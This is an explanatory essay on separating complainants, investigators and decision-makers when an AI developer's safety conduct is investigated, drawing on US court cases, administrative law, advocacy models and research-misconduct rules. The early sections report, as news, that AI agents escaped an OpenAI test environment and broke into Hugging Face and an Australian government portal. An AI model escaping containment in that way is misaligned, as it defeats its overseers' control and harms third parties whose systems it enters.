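# Keeping investigators independent of complainants when AI developers' safety conduct is reviewed

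## Who does what when an AI developer is accused of unsafe conduct

A safety inquiry into an AI developer is meant to establish whether an accusation against the company is true. The accuser may be an employee, a campaign group, a competitor or someone harmed by one of the company's systems. The investigator may work for a regulator, for the company's own board, or for an outside organisation that one of them has hired. Courts, universities and air-accident agencies have long had procedures for this kind of task, but the procedures for AI developers are new and parts of them have not been written yet.

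The need for independent investigators grew in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who say it punished them for speaking up or working with outsiders. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that in the same month, former staff of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described a reckless culture at the firms to the New York City Council.

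### The four roles

The complainant is the person or body whose report or public allegation starts an inquiry or is meant to start one. The respondent is the developer, or the person within it, whose conduct is in question. The investigator gathers and tests the evidence and reports what happened. The decision-maker rules on whether the respondent broke a duty and what the consequences should be.

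Larkfield AI, a fictional developer, has publicly promised to test the final version of every new model for hacking ability, for at least ten working days, before release. In March it releases a model with a safety report in which it claims to have done so. An engineer at Larkfield writes to a state regulator, saying that the tests lasted four days, the team ran them on an earlier version of the model, and her manager knew. She attaches two messages and the name of the test run. She has done the complainant's part by saying what she believes happened and where somebody could look.

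Larkfield, the respondent, preserves its records and responds to the engineer's complaint. It says that the tests took eight days and that the earlier version differed from the final one only in how it formatted its answers. The regulator appoints an outside specialist as investigator. He obtains the server logs, compares the version the team tested with the version customers received, and interviews the testers, including two whom the engineer never mentioned. He reports that the tests did take eight days, that Larkfield trained the model further after the tests, and that he found no evidence of what the manager knew. The engineer was therefore wrong about the length of the tests but right about the version, and Larkfield was wrong to say that the versions differed only in formatting. The engineer's claim about the manager remains unresolved.

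The regulator's enforcement panel is the decision-maker, so the panel, not the investigator, decides whether any of this breaks a duty. It reads the investigator's report, hears Larkfield's reply and rules that the safety report misled the public. The engineer had wanted the model off the market, but the panel orders a new round of tests and a correction.

### Safety conduct and safety frameworks

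Safety conduct is what a developer does, or fails to do, to test, contain, monitor and truthfully describe its AI systems. It includes Larkfield's short tests, the inaccurate report, and a test environment with a gap that lets an agent reach the internet. Disputes about copyright or executive pay fall outside it, even when the same critics raise them alongside safety complaints.

Many complainants accuse a developer of breaking its own safety framework, the rules it publishes on which risks it tests for and which safeguards then apply. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Broadly, the developer names a danger, such as help with breaking into computer networks, and sets the level of model ability at which it would consider that danger serious. It commits to testing whether new models have reached that level and lists the precautions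 it will take if one has, such as tighter security or a narrower release.

The developer's framework is useful to a complainant because specific, dated commitments can be compared with what the company did. Vague commitments such as "appropriate testing" are harder to check than "ten working days on the final version", which an investigator can compare with a log. Because the developer writes the framework and can revise it, the investigator also has to establish which version applied at the time.

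Some US states have gone further and made publication a legal duty, but that duty may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had circulated. According to him, the bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests or to report incidents, and would undo most of the flagship AI laws of California, Illinois and New York.

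### Warnings, allegations and claims of retaliation

People who speak out against AI companies make quite different claims, so an investigator cannot treat them alike, even though the press and politicians tend to call them all whistleblowers.

Jacob Coxon, then 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on the social network X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they operate under, but did not call it fake. The day after his post, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic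 compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what comes next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

His testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October was similar. He told members that developers do not know how to stop AI systems from forming their own goals, that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of them, and that work on the most advanced models should slow down. He also mentioned the Hugging Face break-in, but as an example of what more capable systems might do later, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*.

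An investigator has very little to do here, because Coxon identified no rule that Anthropic had broken and no record that would settle the matter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), replied in public that Coxon's central claim was correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Scientists can argue over such an estimate and legislators can act on it, but an inquiry into conduct cannot find it true or false. By November Coxon had made a somewhat more checkable claim. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he accused Anthropic of planning to let its models build their own successors as early as the following year. An investigator could look for documents describing such a plan, but Coxon would still have to name a duty that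 it breaks.

An allegation in the strict sense is a claim, like the Larkfield engineer's, that somebody broke a rule or a promise. The best-known collection of such allegations is the "OpenAI Files", which two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. In its press release, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) cited more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The two groups accused OpenAI of silencing critics through non-disclosure agreements and threats to their equity, repeatedly failing to keep its safety commitments, and putting product launches ahead of responsible development. They also said that board members with possible conflicts of interest were overseeing the company's restructuring.

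The OpenAI Files are best read as a guide to where evidence may lie. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that much of the material had already appeared in the press, and that the compilers drew on lawsuits, social media posts and open letters. Several of the two hundred sources may therefore go back to one person. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment, but its silence neither supports nor undermines the claims. An investigator who took up the Files would first have to separate the different kinds of claim in them. Whether OpenAI failed to keep a commitment is a question of fact once somebody has named the commitment. "Putting launches first" is a judgement about many decisions at once, and the board members' interests are a matter of corporate governance more than of safety conduct.

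Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, claim retaliation, meaning that the company punished them for raising concerns. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and that OpenAI had given access to its records of the Hugging Face hack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove that access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about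 raising safety concerns or speaking out".

The dispute is about why OpenAI acted, and the evidence that would settle it has little to do with AI. An investigator would want the written policy, the dates on which each researcher raised concerns, the names of those who made the decision, and above all, records of how the company treated other employees who acted as the researchers did. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. Korbak calls that ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that it had not approved the app, and that the app was not its only reason for acting. So far, only OpenAI, a party to the dispute, has investigated.

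Retaliation and unsafe conduct are also separate claims, and proving one does not prove the other. A company may unlawfully punish an employee whose safety concern was mistaken, or may have good grounds to dismiss one whose concern was right. The two claims are easily confused in public. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that, at the hearing where Coxon spoke of extinction, members also questioned OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, about dismissed researchers. Dwyer said that she had no part in the decision and that the company has strong policies against retaliation.

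### Who complains, and what they want

Current employees know the most because they can read the messages and logs, though often only their own team's. Some only want the company to fix the problem, while others may have lost an internal argument or a promotion. Many own shares or expect to, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, as does the fear of dismissal. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns.

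Former employees can speak more freely, but their inside knowledge ends when they leave, and their interests can be hard to judge. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI. When an interviewer at Stanford University asked in November whether they hurt his credibility, he called them "blood money" and added "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Days later he pledged to give their value to AI safety organisations. It is not obvious how owning the shares would have influenced him, because his attacks on OpenAI went against his financial interest, while his attacks on Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, could in principle have served it.

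Watchdog groups rely on public information and what insiders give them. Their strength is the patience to compare years of a company's promises with its record. They usually want to put pressure on the company, and they say so. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, argues for being able to bring down "the immediate hammer of fierce public and expert outrage", because governments may move too slowly. He thinks this works partly because companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the bad guys. He may well be right, but outrage can put pressure on a company before anyone has checked the facts.

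Injured third parties know the damage in detail but know little about its cause. Hugging Face could study its own servers, but not the test setup at OpenAI. Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June 2026. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company took "way too long to inform the Government". Victims tend to want repair, compensation and earlier notice next time, and they may prefer that nobody examine their own defences.

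Rivals understand the technology, know what a proper test costs, and often employ people who used to work for the respondent. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" as he left for Anthropic. Nolan lists both among OpenAI's critics. Both had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI, and both went on to work at a company that competes with it for customers and staff.

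Politicians know the least firsthand about a developer's conduct, but they have the most power to find out. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after her office warned them of subpoenas, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Menin also wanted to pass a package of AI bills, which a dramatic hearing makes easier. One of the bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, adding a financial motive to any others an employee has.

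None of these motives makes a complaint false. They tell an investigator which parts need a second source.

### Independence in two directions

An investigator is independent in fact if nobody influences the findings, and independent in appearance if the investigator has no ties that would make a reasonable observer doubt this. Financial auditors use the same terms. If the Larkfield investigator owns shares in Larkfield but ignores them entirely, he is independent in fact but not in appearance. If he has no visible ties but softens a paragraph in the hope of a contract from the company next year, he is independent in appearance but not in fact. Rules on independence deal largely with appearances because outsiders can check for shares but not for hopes of future work.

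Most discussion of an investigator's independence concerns independence from the accused, such as who pays the investigator, who controls access to the records, and who may edit the report. Independence from the accuser gets less attention, but an investigator can lose it in much the same ways. The investigator may share a funder with the complainant, have campaigned with them, or have announced before the inquiry what it ought to find. The Hugging Face investigation raised both concerns, since OpenAI allowed METR only a limited inquiry and METR, according to the Hindustan Times, engaged a researcher who had publicly urged an inquiry. Neither fact shows that the findings were wrong, but each gives sceptics a reason to question them. The field is also small, so a person who understands these systems well enough to investigate them has quite likely worked for a developer, for its rival, or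 alongside the complainants.

An investigator can be independent of the complainant and still be in contact with her. The Larkfield investigator needs the engineer's messages and will probably call her more than once. But she does not choose his questions or witnesses, or approve his wording.

This leaves the practical questions of how an inquiry into an AI developer can keep the investigator separate from both the accuser and the judge, and whether regulators and review boards can act on complaints without letting complainants steer their work.

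## Why accusing, investigating and deciding are kept apart

The reasons for dividing an inquiry among different people do not all support the same division. The court cases mostly concern the decision-maker. Under them, an accuser may not rule on the accusation, but one body may often investigate and then rule. The argument against letting the complainant investigate has more to do with how evidence works. There is also a serious argument from economics that a single neutral investigator can be worse value for money than two partisan ones.

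### No one may judge their own cause

US courts treat the principle that no one may judge their own case as part of due process, the constitutional guarantee that public bodies will follow fair procedures before they take away someone's liberty or property. Due process binds only governments, so a regulator must follow it but a private developer's board need not. The court cases are still a useful guide to which combinations of roles cause problems.

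The U.S. Supreme Court applied the maxim in *In re Murchison* (1955). Michigan allowed a judge to sit alone as a grand jury, the body that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to charge anyone. One such judge questioned a Detroit policeman, Murchison, about gambling and bribery and concluded he was lying. Another witness, White, refused to answer without his lawyer. The judge charged both men with contempt, tried them himself in open court and convicted them.

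The Supreme Court overturned the convictions for two reasons. First, the judge had brought the charges himself, so he could not be wholly indifferent to whether they succeeded. When Murchison's lawyer asked for a two-day postponement, the judge replied that "we" could use the time to check Murchison's story, as though he belonged to the prosecution. Second, the judge used private knowledge to convict White. He relied on how insolent White had been in the secret session, which he admitted the record did not show, and White's lawyer could hardly cross-examine him about it.

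Three justices dissented, writing that nobody had shown the judge was biased and that federal judges could already punish contempt they had seen in their own courtrooms. The second point somewhat weakens the argument about the judge's stake, since a judge who has just been insulted in open court has a stake too. It weakens the argument about private knowledge less, because other people in an open courtroom see what the judge sees. The argument about private knowledge matters more for an AI inquiry. If a member of the panel judging Larkfield had taken a long private call from the engineer, Larkfield could not answer whatever impression the call had left.

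Twenty years later, in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read the maxim as a general ban on investigating and then deciding. A Wisconsin licensing board made up of practising doctors had investigated whether Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic and split fees. When the board scheduled a hearing on suspending his licence, a lower court blocked it because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

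The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It presumed that officials who decide cases are honest, so anyone who objects to their both investigating and deciding has to show a real risk of prejudgment. It also noted that judges sign arrest warrants and then preside over the trials. A judge needs only probable cause to sign a warrant, meaning enough evidence to go ahead, and can later acquit without contradicting that finding. The board also lacked the private knowledge that troubled the Court in *Murchison*, since Larkin and his lawyer were free to attend the investigative hearings, and the lawyer did.

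The ruling has limits, several of which are relevant to AI. The Court said that a decision-maker may not have a financial stake in the outcome or have been the target of personal abuse from the party in the case. Where the law provides for a review of a decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must conduct it. The Court also listed lower-court rulings against individual officials, without saying whether it agreed with them. One concerned a trade commissioner who had worked as a lawyer for a Senate subcommittee investigating many of the same facts. Another concerned a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission who had helped investigate the case as one of its employees. An AI regulator will probably recruit from developers, watchdog groups and legislative staffs, so it should expect the same challenge.

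In a footnote, the Court distinguished an earlier case in which a school board was the victim of an employee's statements, brought the charges against him and then judged the facts. A developer that dismisses a critic after its own internal investigation, as OpenAI did with its three researchers, has much the same three roles. The constitutional rule does not apply to such a developer, but there is the same reason to distrust the result.

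The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter rule for accusers in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). As district attorney of Philadelphia in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, a lower court found that the trial prosecutor had hidden evidence and threw out the death sentence. The state appealed to Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He refused to step aside and joined the decision to reinstate the sentence.

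The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that Castille's participation was unconstitutional. It ruled that a judge must withdraw after "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" about the defendant. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the problem remained even though years had passed and many other people had been involved. It also made no difference whether Castille's vote had decided the case, because each member of a court influences the others in discussion. A review board therefore could not justify including one accuser by showing that the vote would have gone the same way without him.

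In *Withrow*, the Court doubted that board members would become so "psychologically wedded" to their complaints that they could not change their minds. In *Williams*, it used the same phrase to explain why Castille might be unable to change his. The difference was that the doctors on the *Withrow* board had found grounds for a hearing, while Castille had personally authorised prosecutors to seek the death penalty.

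Neither *Withrow* nor *Murchison* cites an experiment for this psychological claim. The justices relied on what they called experience and on a "realistic appraisal" of human weakness. That is a sensible basis for a rule about who may judge a case, because the rule has to apply before anyone can tell whether a particular judge is biased. But it does not show how often accusers go on to misread the evidence, or how badly.

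The boundary between the two cases is also unsettled. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, a law journal article, notes that *Williams* did not mention agencies, but argues that it raises a substantial question about those that investigate, charge and then decide. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission both work this way. A commissioner's vote to charge a company is closer to what Castille did than to what a judge does in signing a warrant. But *Withrow* expressly approved of agency members who authorise charges and then take part in the hearing, and *Williams* did not overrule it.

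### The wall inside an agency

Congress had already dealt with part of the problem in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before then, one immigration official could run almost an entire deportation case. According to Justia's summary of *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the "presiding inspector" questioned the immigrant, cross-examined the immigrant's witnesses, presented the evidence for the charges and could add a charge of his own. He then drafted the findings and the proposed order.

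Under section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision (GovInfo). The official who presides over the hearing may not be supervised by the investigators, and may consult someone about a disputed fact only if all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (OpenJurist), an appeals court described the rule as an effort to limit the unfairness of putting all these powers in one agency.

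Section 554(d) exempts from this separation "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency", which in practice means the commissioners or whoever else heads the agency. They may read the staff's findings, approve the charges and later rule on them. If a federal agency took on Larkfield's case under these rules, the employee who pulled the server logs could not help draft the ruling, but the commissioners who had read his memo and voted to charge Larkfield could sign it. The Act also exempts decisions on first-time licences, so a federal agency that licensed new AI models would not need this separation when it granted or refused the first licence.

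There is a practical argument for the exemption. Someone has to be answerable for both which cases an agency brings and how it interprets the law, and if the agency's heads could do only one of these, its cases might stop matching its interpretation. The European Commission also combines the functions, since it can both investigate providers of general-purpose AI models and fine them. But the exemption lets an agency's most powerful officials take part in both bringing a case and deciding it, which gives a company facing charges reason for concern.

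### What a fresh investigation adds

None of these cases forbids an accuser to investigate, and prosecutors and police officers routinely do both. The argument for having someone other than the complainant investigate concerns what the decision-maker can learn.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 AI releases broke a testing promise. Suppose too that employees complain about 60% of those releases and, through error or suspicion, 20% of the other 800. There will be 120 true complaints and 160 false ones, so a given complaint has a 43% chance of being true. That is easily high enough to justify an investigation, but most of the accused developers have kept their promise.

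Suppose an investigator then obtains server logs that the complainant has never seen, and the logs show signs of a breach in half of the true cases and a tenth of the false ones. These signs appear in 60 true cases and 16 false ones, so finding them raises the chance that the complaint is true to 79%. If the logs show no such signs, the chance falls to 29%. The investigation is worth doing because it can move the estimate in either direction.

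An investigator who only rereads the complainant's messages and talks to her again learns almost nothing that the 43% estimate didn't already take into account. He may find her sincere and her documents genuine, and may honestly write that his inquiry "confirmed" the complaint, but the chance that she is right is still about 43%. A panel that took "confirmed" to mean a new finding would put the chance at 79%, and would punish many innocent developers because it counted the same evidence twice.

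Witnesses who have talked to each other may be repeating a single account. If an engineer tells four colleagues something at lunch and they repeat it to the panel, the panel has one source, not five. Anyone counting the sources in the OpenAI Files would first need to check whether any of them rely on the same person's account.

Gathering new records is not enough if the investigator has already made up his mind. Suppose he believes the complaint so firmly that he reads every ambiguous log as a breach, and confirms 90% of true complaints and 60% of false ones. His confirmation is then only one and a half times as likely when the complaint is true as when it is false, so it raises the probability that the complaint is true from 43% to just 53%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, and measuring the actual bias would require experiments with real investigators. But if an investigator's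 prior belief is strong enough, even an expensive inquiry adds little to what the panel learned from the original complaint. The same is true if he is sure from the start that the developer is innocent, because his failure to find a breach is then only weak evidence that there was none.

So the investigator needs to find evidence that the complainant did not supply, and to consider whether it counts against her. A complainant can't do either very well. The Larkfield engineer had access to her own team's messages and had already concluded that her manager knew. Someone else was more likely to compare the two versions of the model and to report that the tests had in fact taken eight days.

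### The case for two partisans

Economists have questioned whether a neutral investigator is the best way to establish the facts. Tirole (1993) proposed in *The Internal Organization of Government* that advocates of opposed interests could bring out more about a policy's pros and cons than officials who each try to serve the public as a whole. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) turned this idea into a formal model in *Advocates*. In court, for example, neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer has the job of finding the truth, but a judge who hears both may get close to it.

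*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model's assumptions. There may be evidence for one side, for the other, for both or for neither. Looking for each side's evidence takes effort that the employer cannot verify. The employer's contract can base pay only on the decision that follows, not on the evidence itself. If evidence turns up for just one side, the decision favours that side. If it turns up for both sides or for neither, things stay as they are.

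Suppose a regulator has put a temporary limit on the use of Larkfield's model. The regulator can now withdraw the model, lift the limit or leave it in place. A search for evidence against Larkfield and a search for evidence in its favour each cost $30,000 and have a one-in-four chance of finding something.

If the regulator hires two advocates, the one arguing against Larkfield is paid only if the regulator withdraws the model. That happens when he finds something and his opponent does not, which has a probability of one quarter times three quarters, or 18.75%. A fee of $160,000 therefore pays him $30,000 on average, which is what his search costs. The other advocate receives the same fee if the regulator lifts the limit, which is equally likely. On average the regulator pays $60,000 in total, the cost of the two searches.

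Now suppose it hires one neutral person to make both searches, and pays her whenever the evidence leads to a change in either direction. If she looks for only one side's evidence, she has a 25% chance of being paid. If she looks for both, the chance rises only to 37.5%, because sometimes she will find evidence on each side, the two findings will cancel out, and she will get nothing.

| The neutral investigator's effort | Chance of a fee | Average gain if the fee is $160,000 | Average gain if the fee is $240,000 |
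|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One side only | 25% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Both sides | 37.5% | $0 | $30,000 |

With a fee of $160,000, she does best by searching only one side. The second search costs her $30,000 and raises her chance of a fee by only 12.5 percentage points, so the fee has to reach $240,000 to make it worthwhile. At that fee, the regulator pays an average of $90,000 for work that costs $60,000.

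Let K be the cost of a search and x the chance that it succeeds. Beniers and colleagues show that an advocate whose opponent also searches once needs a fee of K/[x(1 − x)]. Under the same assumptions, the neutral investigator needs K/[x(1 − 2x)], and the regulator overpays her by 2Kx/(1 − 2x). Her fee grows without limit as x approaches one half. At one half or above, no fee can motivate her to make the second search, because it would eliminate at least as many paid outcomes as it created.

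The argument follows from its assumptions, but several of them do not hold for AI inquiries. The most important is that the investigator's pay depends on the decision. A regulator can instead pay a fixed fee and ask for a record of the searches, and most people would distrust an investigator who earned more by getting a model withdrawn. A fixed fee does not entirely solve the problem, because the investigator may do less work than she should. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) also extended the model to contracts that pay for the information provided, and partisans still cost less than impartial agents.

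The model also assumes that each side has separate evidence, but in a dispute about conduct one record often serves both. Larkfield's records supported the company on the length of the tests and the engineer on the version. An investigator who opens such records has already done much of the search for each side's evidence, so she has less to gain by stopping halfway.

The two advocates in the example face equal costs when searching for evidence, and neither can hide or forge what they find. In practice, the developer holds the logs, and the complainant may have lost access to them on the day she complained. Her advocate would have to spend far more than the developer's and would still find much less evidence, while the developer's advocate could withhold damaging files.

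When Beniers and colleagues let the two advocates search over two rounds, they found that the employer has to overpay them too, because one side's early discovery would otherwise discourage the other from continuing. If each round of search costs $30,000 and the first round has the odds used above, then under their formula each advocate receives $127,500 more than the cost of searching. Having the advocates take turns reduces the overpayment, but the inquiry then takes longer or each side gets less time to search.

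The model still offers a good reason to hear both sides properly. The engineer and Larkfield each know where to look for weaknesses in the other's account, and a neutral investigator who shut them out would miss things. But the model doesn't support letting either of them decide, because its decision-maker is always a third person. It also assumes an advocate on each side, whereas a complainant who became the investigator would be a partisan with nobody arguing the other side.

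### What separation costs

Every handover takes time. The Larkfield investigator has to write up what he knows, the panel has to learn it, and the company has to get a chance to reply, all while customers go on using the model. A regulator can act in the meantime if the law gives it temporary powers. Wisconsin's law allowed the medical board to suspend a doctor for up to three months without formal proceedings, although the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the board could do so before any hearing. Review by someone else is more important after an early order like this, because the person who signed the order will be tempted to defend it.

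Separation can also leave the people who decide knowing less than the people who investigated. Few people in the field can read a training log, so a regulator with five such experts will not want to keep four of them out of the decision. Section 554(d) partly addresses this by letting investigators appear as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings. The panel can ask the specialist whatever it likes, provided that Larkfield hears the answer and can dispute it. After *Murchison*, losing the chance to consult the specialist privately is a minor drawback.

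The last drawback of separating the roles is that each person can deny responsibility for the outcome. The engineer can say that she only raised a concern, the investigator that he only reported facts, and the panel that it only followed the report. Pennsylvania made a similar argument in *Williams*, saying that Castille's approval had taken no longer than reading a page-and-a-half memo. The Court refused to believe that he had treated so grave a decision so lightly. In an AI inquiry, the simplest protection is to record who made each decision, including decisions not to examine something.

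Given these costs, an inquiry should treat some separations as mandatory and others as negotiable. The complainant must not decide the case, and neither should anyone who has campaigned for the accusation or has a financial stake in it. Nobody may review their own decision. The complainant should not run the investigation either, but the reason is to protect the quality of the evidence rather than to satisfy a constitutional rule. If a very small regulator needed the complainant's help to explain a log, that would do little harm as long as someone else chose which logs to open and checked her interpretation.

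A full institutional split between investigator and decision-maker is desirable but harder to insist on. *Withrow* allows one body to do both, and the evidence argument requires only a decision-maker who can still be persuaded that the investigator was wrong. A simpler arrangement can provide much of the benefit. After the lower court's ruling, the Wisconsin board began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and keeping the rest away from it until the hearing. A three-person AI panel could do the same immediately, although the two who decide would still be judging the work of a colleague they see regularly.

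## Receiving a complaint and deciding whether to investigate

Before anyone can investigate Larkfield, someone at the regulator has to decide that the engineer's letter warrants it. A complainant has more influence at this stage than at any later one, because the regulator usually has only her account. If it simply adopts her description of the problem, she determines the direction of the inquiry before an investigator is appointed.

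The fullest written procedure for this stage comes from science. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds medical research through a group of agencies called the Public Health Service. Universities, hospitals and laboratories that take this money must follow the procedure when someone accuses a researcher of faking results. The current version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), is part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to allegations received since 1 January 2026.

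### From a letter to a written scope

An intake officer first logs the complaint, keeping the original wording, date and attachments. The log should have one entry per claim, so if fifty people forward the same post about Larkfield, the officer should record one claim with fifty senders.

Someone with legal powers over the company then has to secure the records. The engineer should not do this herself, because copying more files may break her contract and would let Larkfield say later that she altered them. Under the research rule, a university must whenever possible collect a researcher's data before it tells him about the allegation or at the same time (*Responsibilities of Institutions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the HHS office that oversees the rule, also advises universities in its *Guidance on Institutional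 Assessments* (2025) not to contact him during the first screening.

An AI regulator can't follow that sequence, because the developer holds the logs. It has to warn Larkfield early or risk losing the logs to routine deletion. An early order to keep records is usually safer, and if it covers every model test since January, it doesn't have to reveal what the complaint is about. Under the research rule, destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct only if the researcher did it knowingly or intentionally after learning of the allegations. If AI law had the same provision, a developer that wiped its logs every thirty days would face no penalty for logs deleted before the order arrived.

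Next, a lawyer checks whether the complaint's subject, company and dates fall within the regulator's powers. Many complaints fail this check. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity Summary Report* for the year to June 2024 lists 13 of 50 new allegations as something other than fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A complaint about unpaid overtime at Larkfield, for example, may be justified but outside an AI regulator's powers. The lawyer should pass such complaints to whoever can deal with them.

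The intake officer and a technical adviser then split what is left into claims that a record could prove wrong. The Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Outcomes*, a collection of case summaries, describes a whistleblower's complaint that a senior public official had overstepped their authority and intimidated people. The Ombudsman divided it into nine allegations and found that eight fell short of the threshold. A single verdict on the whole complaint would have hidden either the eight that fell short or the one that remained. The Larkfield letter contains three claims that can be checked this way, about the length of the tests, the version and the manager.

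The adviser screens each claim separately, asking whether it is specific, credible and serious enough to investigate. The first two pass easily, since the engineer named the test run and the server logs would show its length and the model version. The claim about the manager is weaker because it concerns what somebody knew, but it passes too, because an investigator could find evidence in the manager's messages and the testers' memories. Whoever screens the claims should not sit on the panel that later rules on them.

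The head of the regulator's investigations unit should write the scope. The engineer should not draft it, even though she knows the tests best. She would probably ask why Larkfield cut the tests to four days, which assumes the one claim that turned out to be false. She might also leave out her own team's work and the further training that Larkfield did after the tests, which she did not mention in her letter. A complainant who writes the questions can steer the findings without saying anything untrue. Larkfield should not draft the scope either, since it would be tempted to ask only about the number of days.

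A neutral scope would cover how long the tests lasted, which version the team used, how that version differed from the one customers received, and what the managers responsible knew. The intake officer can still read the list of claims back to the engineer to catch misunderstandings, without giving her control of the wording.

Finally, the adviser records why each claim went forward or did not, and a colleague checks the reasons. Research institutions must document a refusal in enough detail for ORI to review it later and keep the file for seven years. COGR, an association of research universities, has a template for this. The record is most important when a claim is refused, because there will be no investigation report for a reviewer to check.

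### The research rule from complaint to ruling

The rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. An "inquiry" under the rule is a preliminary review that cannot end in a finding of misconduct.

| Stage | Who acts | Test at this stage | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Research integrity officer or another named official | The claim fits the definition, concerns research with Public Health Service support, and is specific and credible enough to point to possible evidence | "Promptly" |
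| Inquiry | The officer or a committee of experts | There is a reasonable basis for thinking that the claim fits the definition, and early fact-finding indicates that it may have substance | 90 days |
| Investigation | Usually a committee | Misconduct is more likely than not | 180 days, including the institution's decision |
| Institutional decision | A deciding official who is not the integrity officer | The same | Within the 180 days |
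| Federal oversight | ORI | The institution's work was fair, thorough and competent enough to support its conclusions | None fixed |

Suppose a technician tells a university that a researcher invented the results for six mice. The integrity officer reads the published paper and perhaps talks to the technician informally, but reviews only readily accessible information. If the claim meets the three criteria, the university must open an inquiry. The officer copies the data and notifies the researcher in writing, and the researcher may comment on the inquiry report.

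If the case proceeds, the university must start the investigation within 30 days. The committee interviews the researcher, the technician and anyone else likely to know something relevant, including witnesses the researcher names. It records and transcribes the interviews. The researcher may not sit in on the witnesses' interviews, but he receives the transcripts and the draft report, and has 30 days to respond. The committee must also follow up significant leads, even when they point to misconduct the technician did not allege.

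To find misconduct, the institution must prove that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The researcher must prove any defence raised, though the institution must give due weight to credible evidence of an honest mistake.

Under the conflict rules, nobody who carries out any part of the procedure may have an unresolved personal, professional or financial conflict with the complainant, the respondent or a witness, so a friend of the technician is as unsuitable as a friend of the researcher. For committee members, the institution must also deal with potential or perceived conflicts. The rules separate investigating from deciding less strictly, requiring only that the integrity officer and the deciding official be different people. Alabama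 A&M University's own policy is stricter. It says the deciding official should have had no direct part in the assessment, inquiry or investigation, though appointing the people who did that work does not count as taking part.

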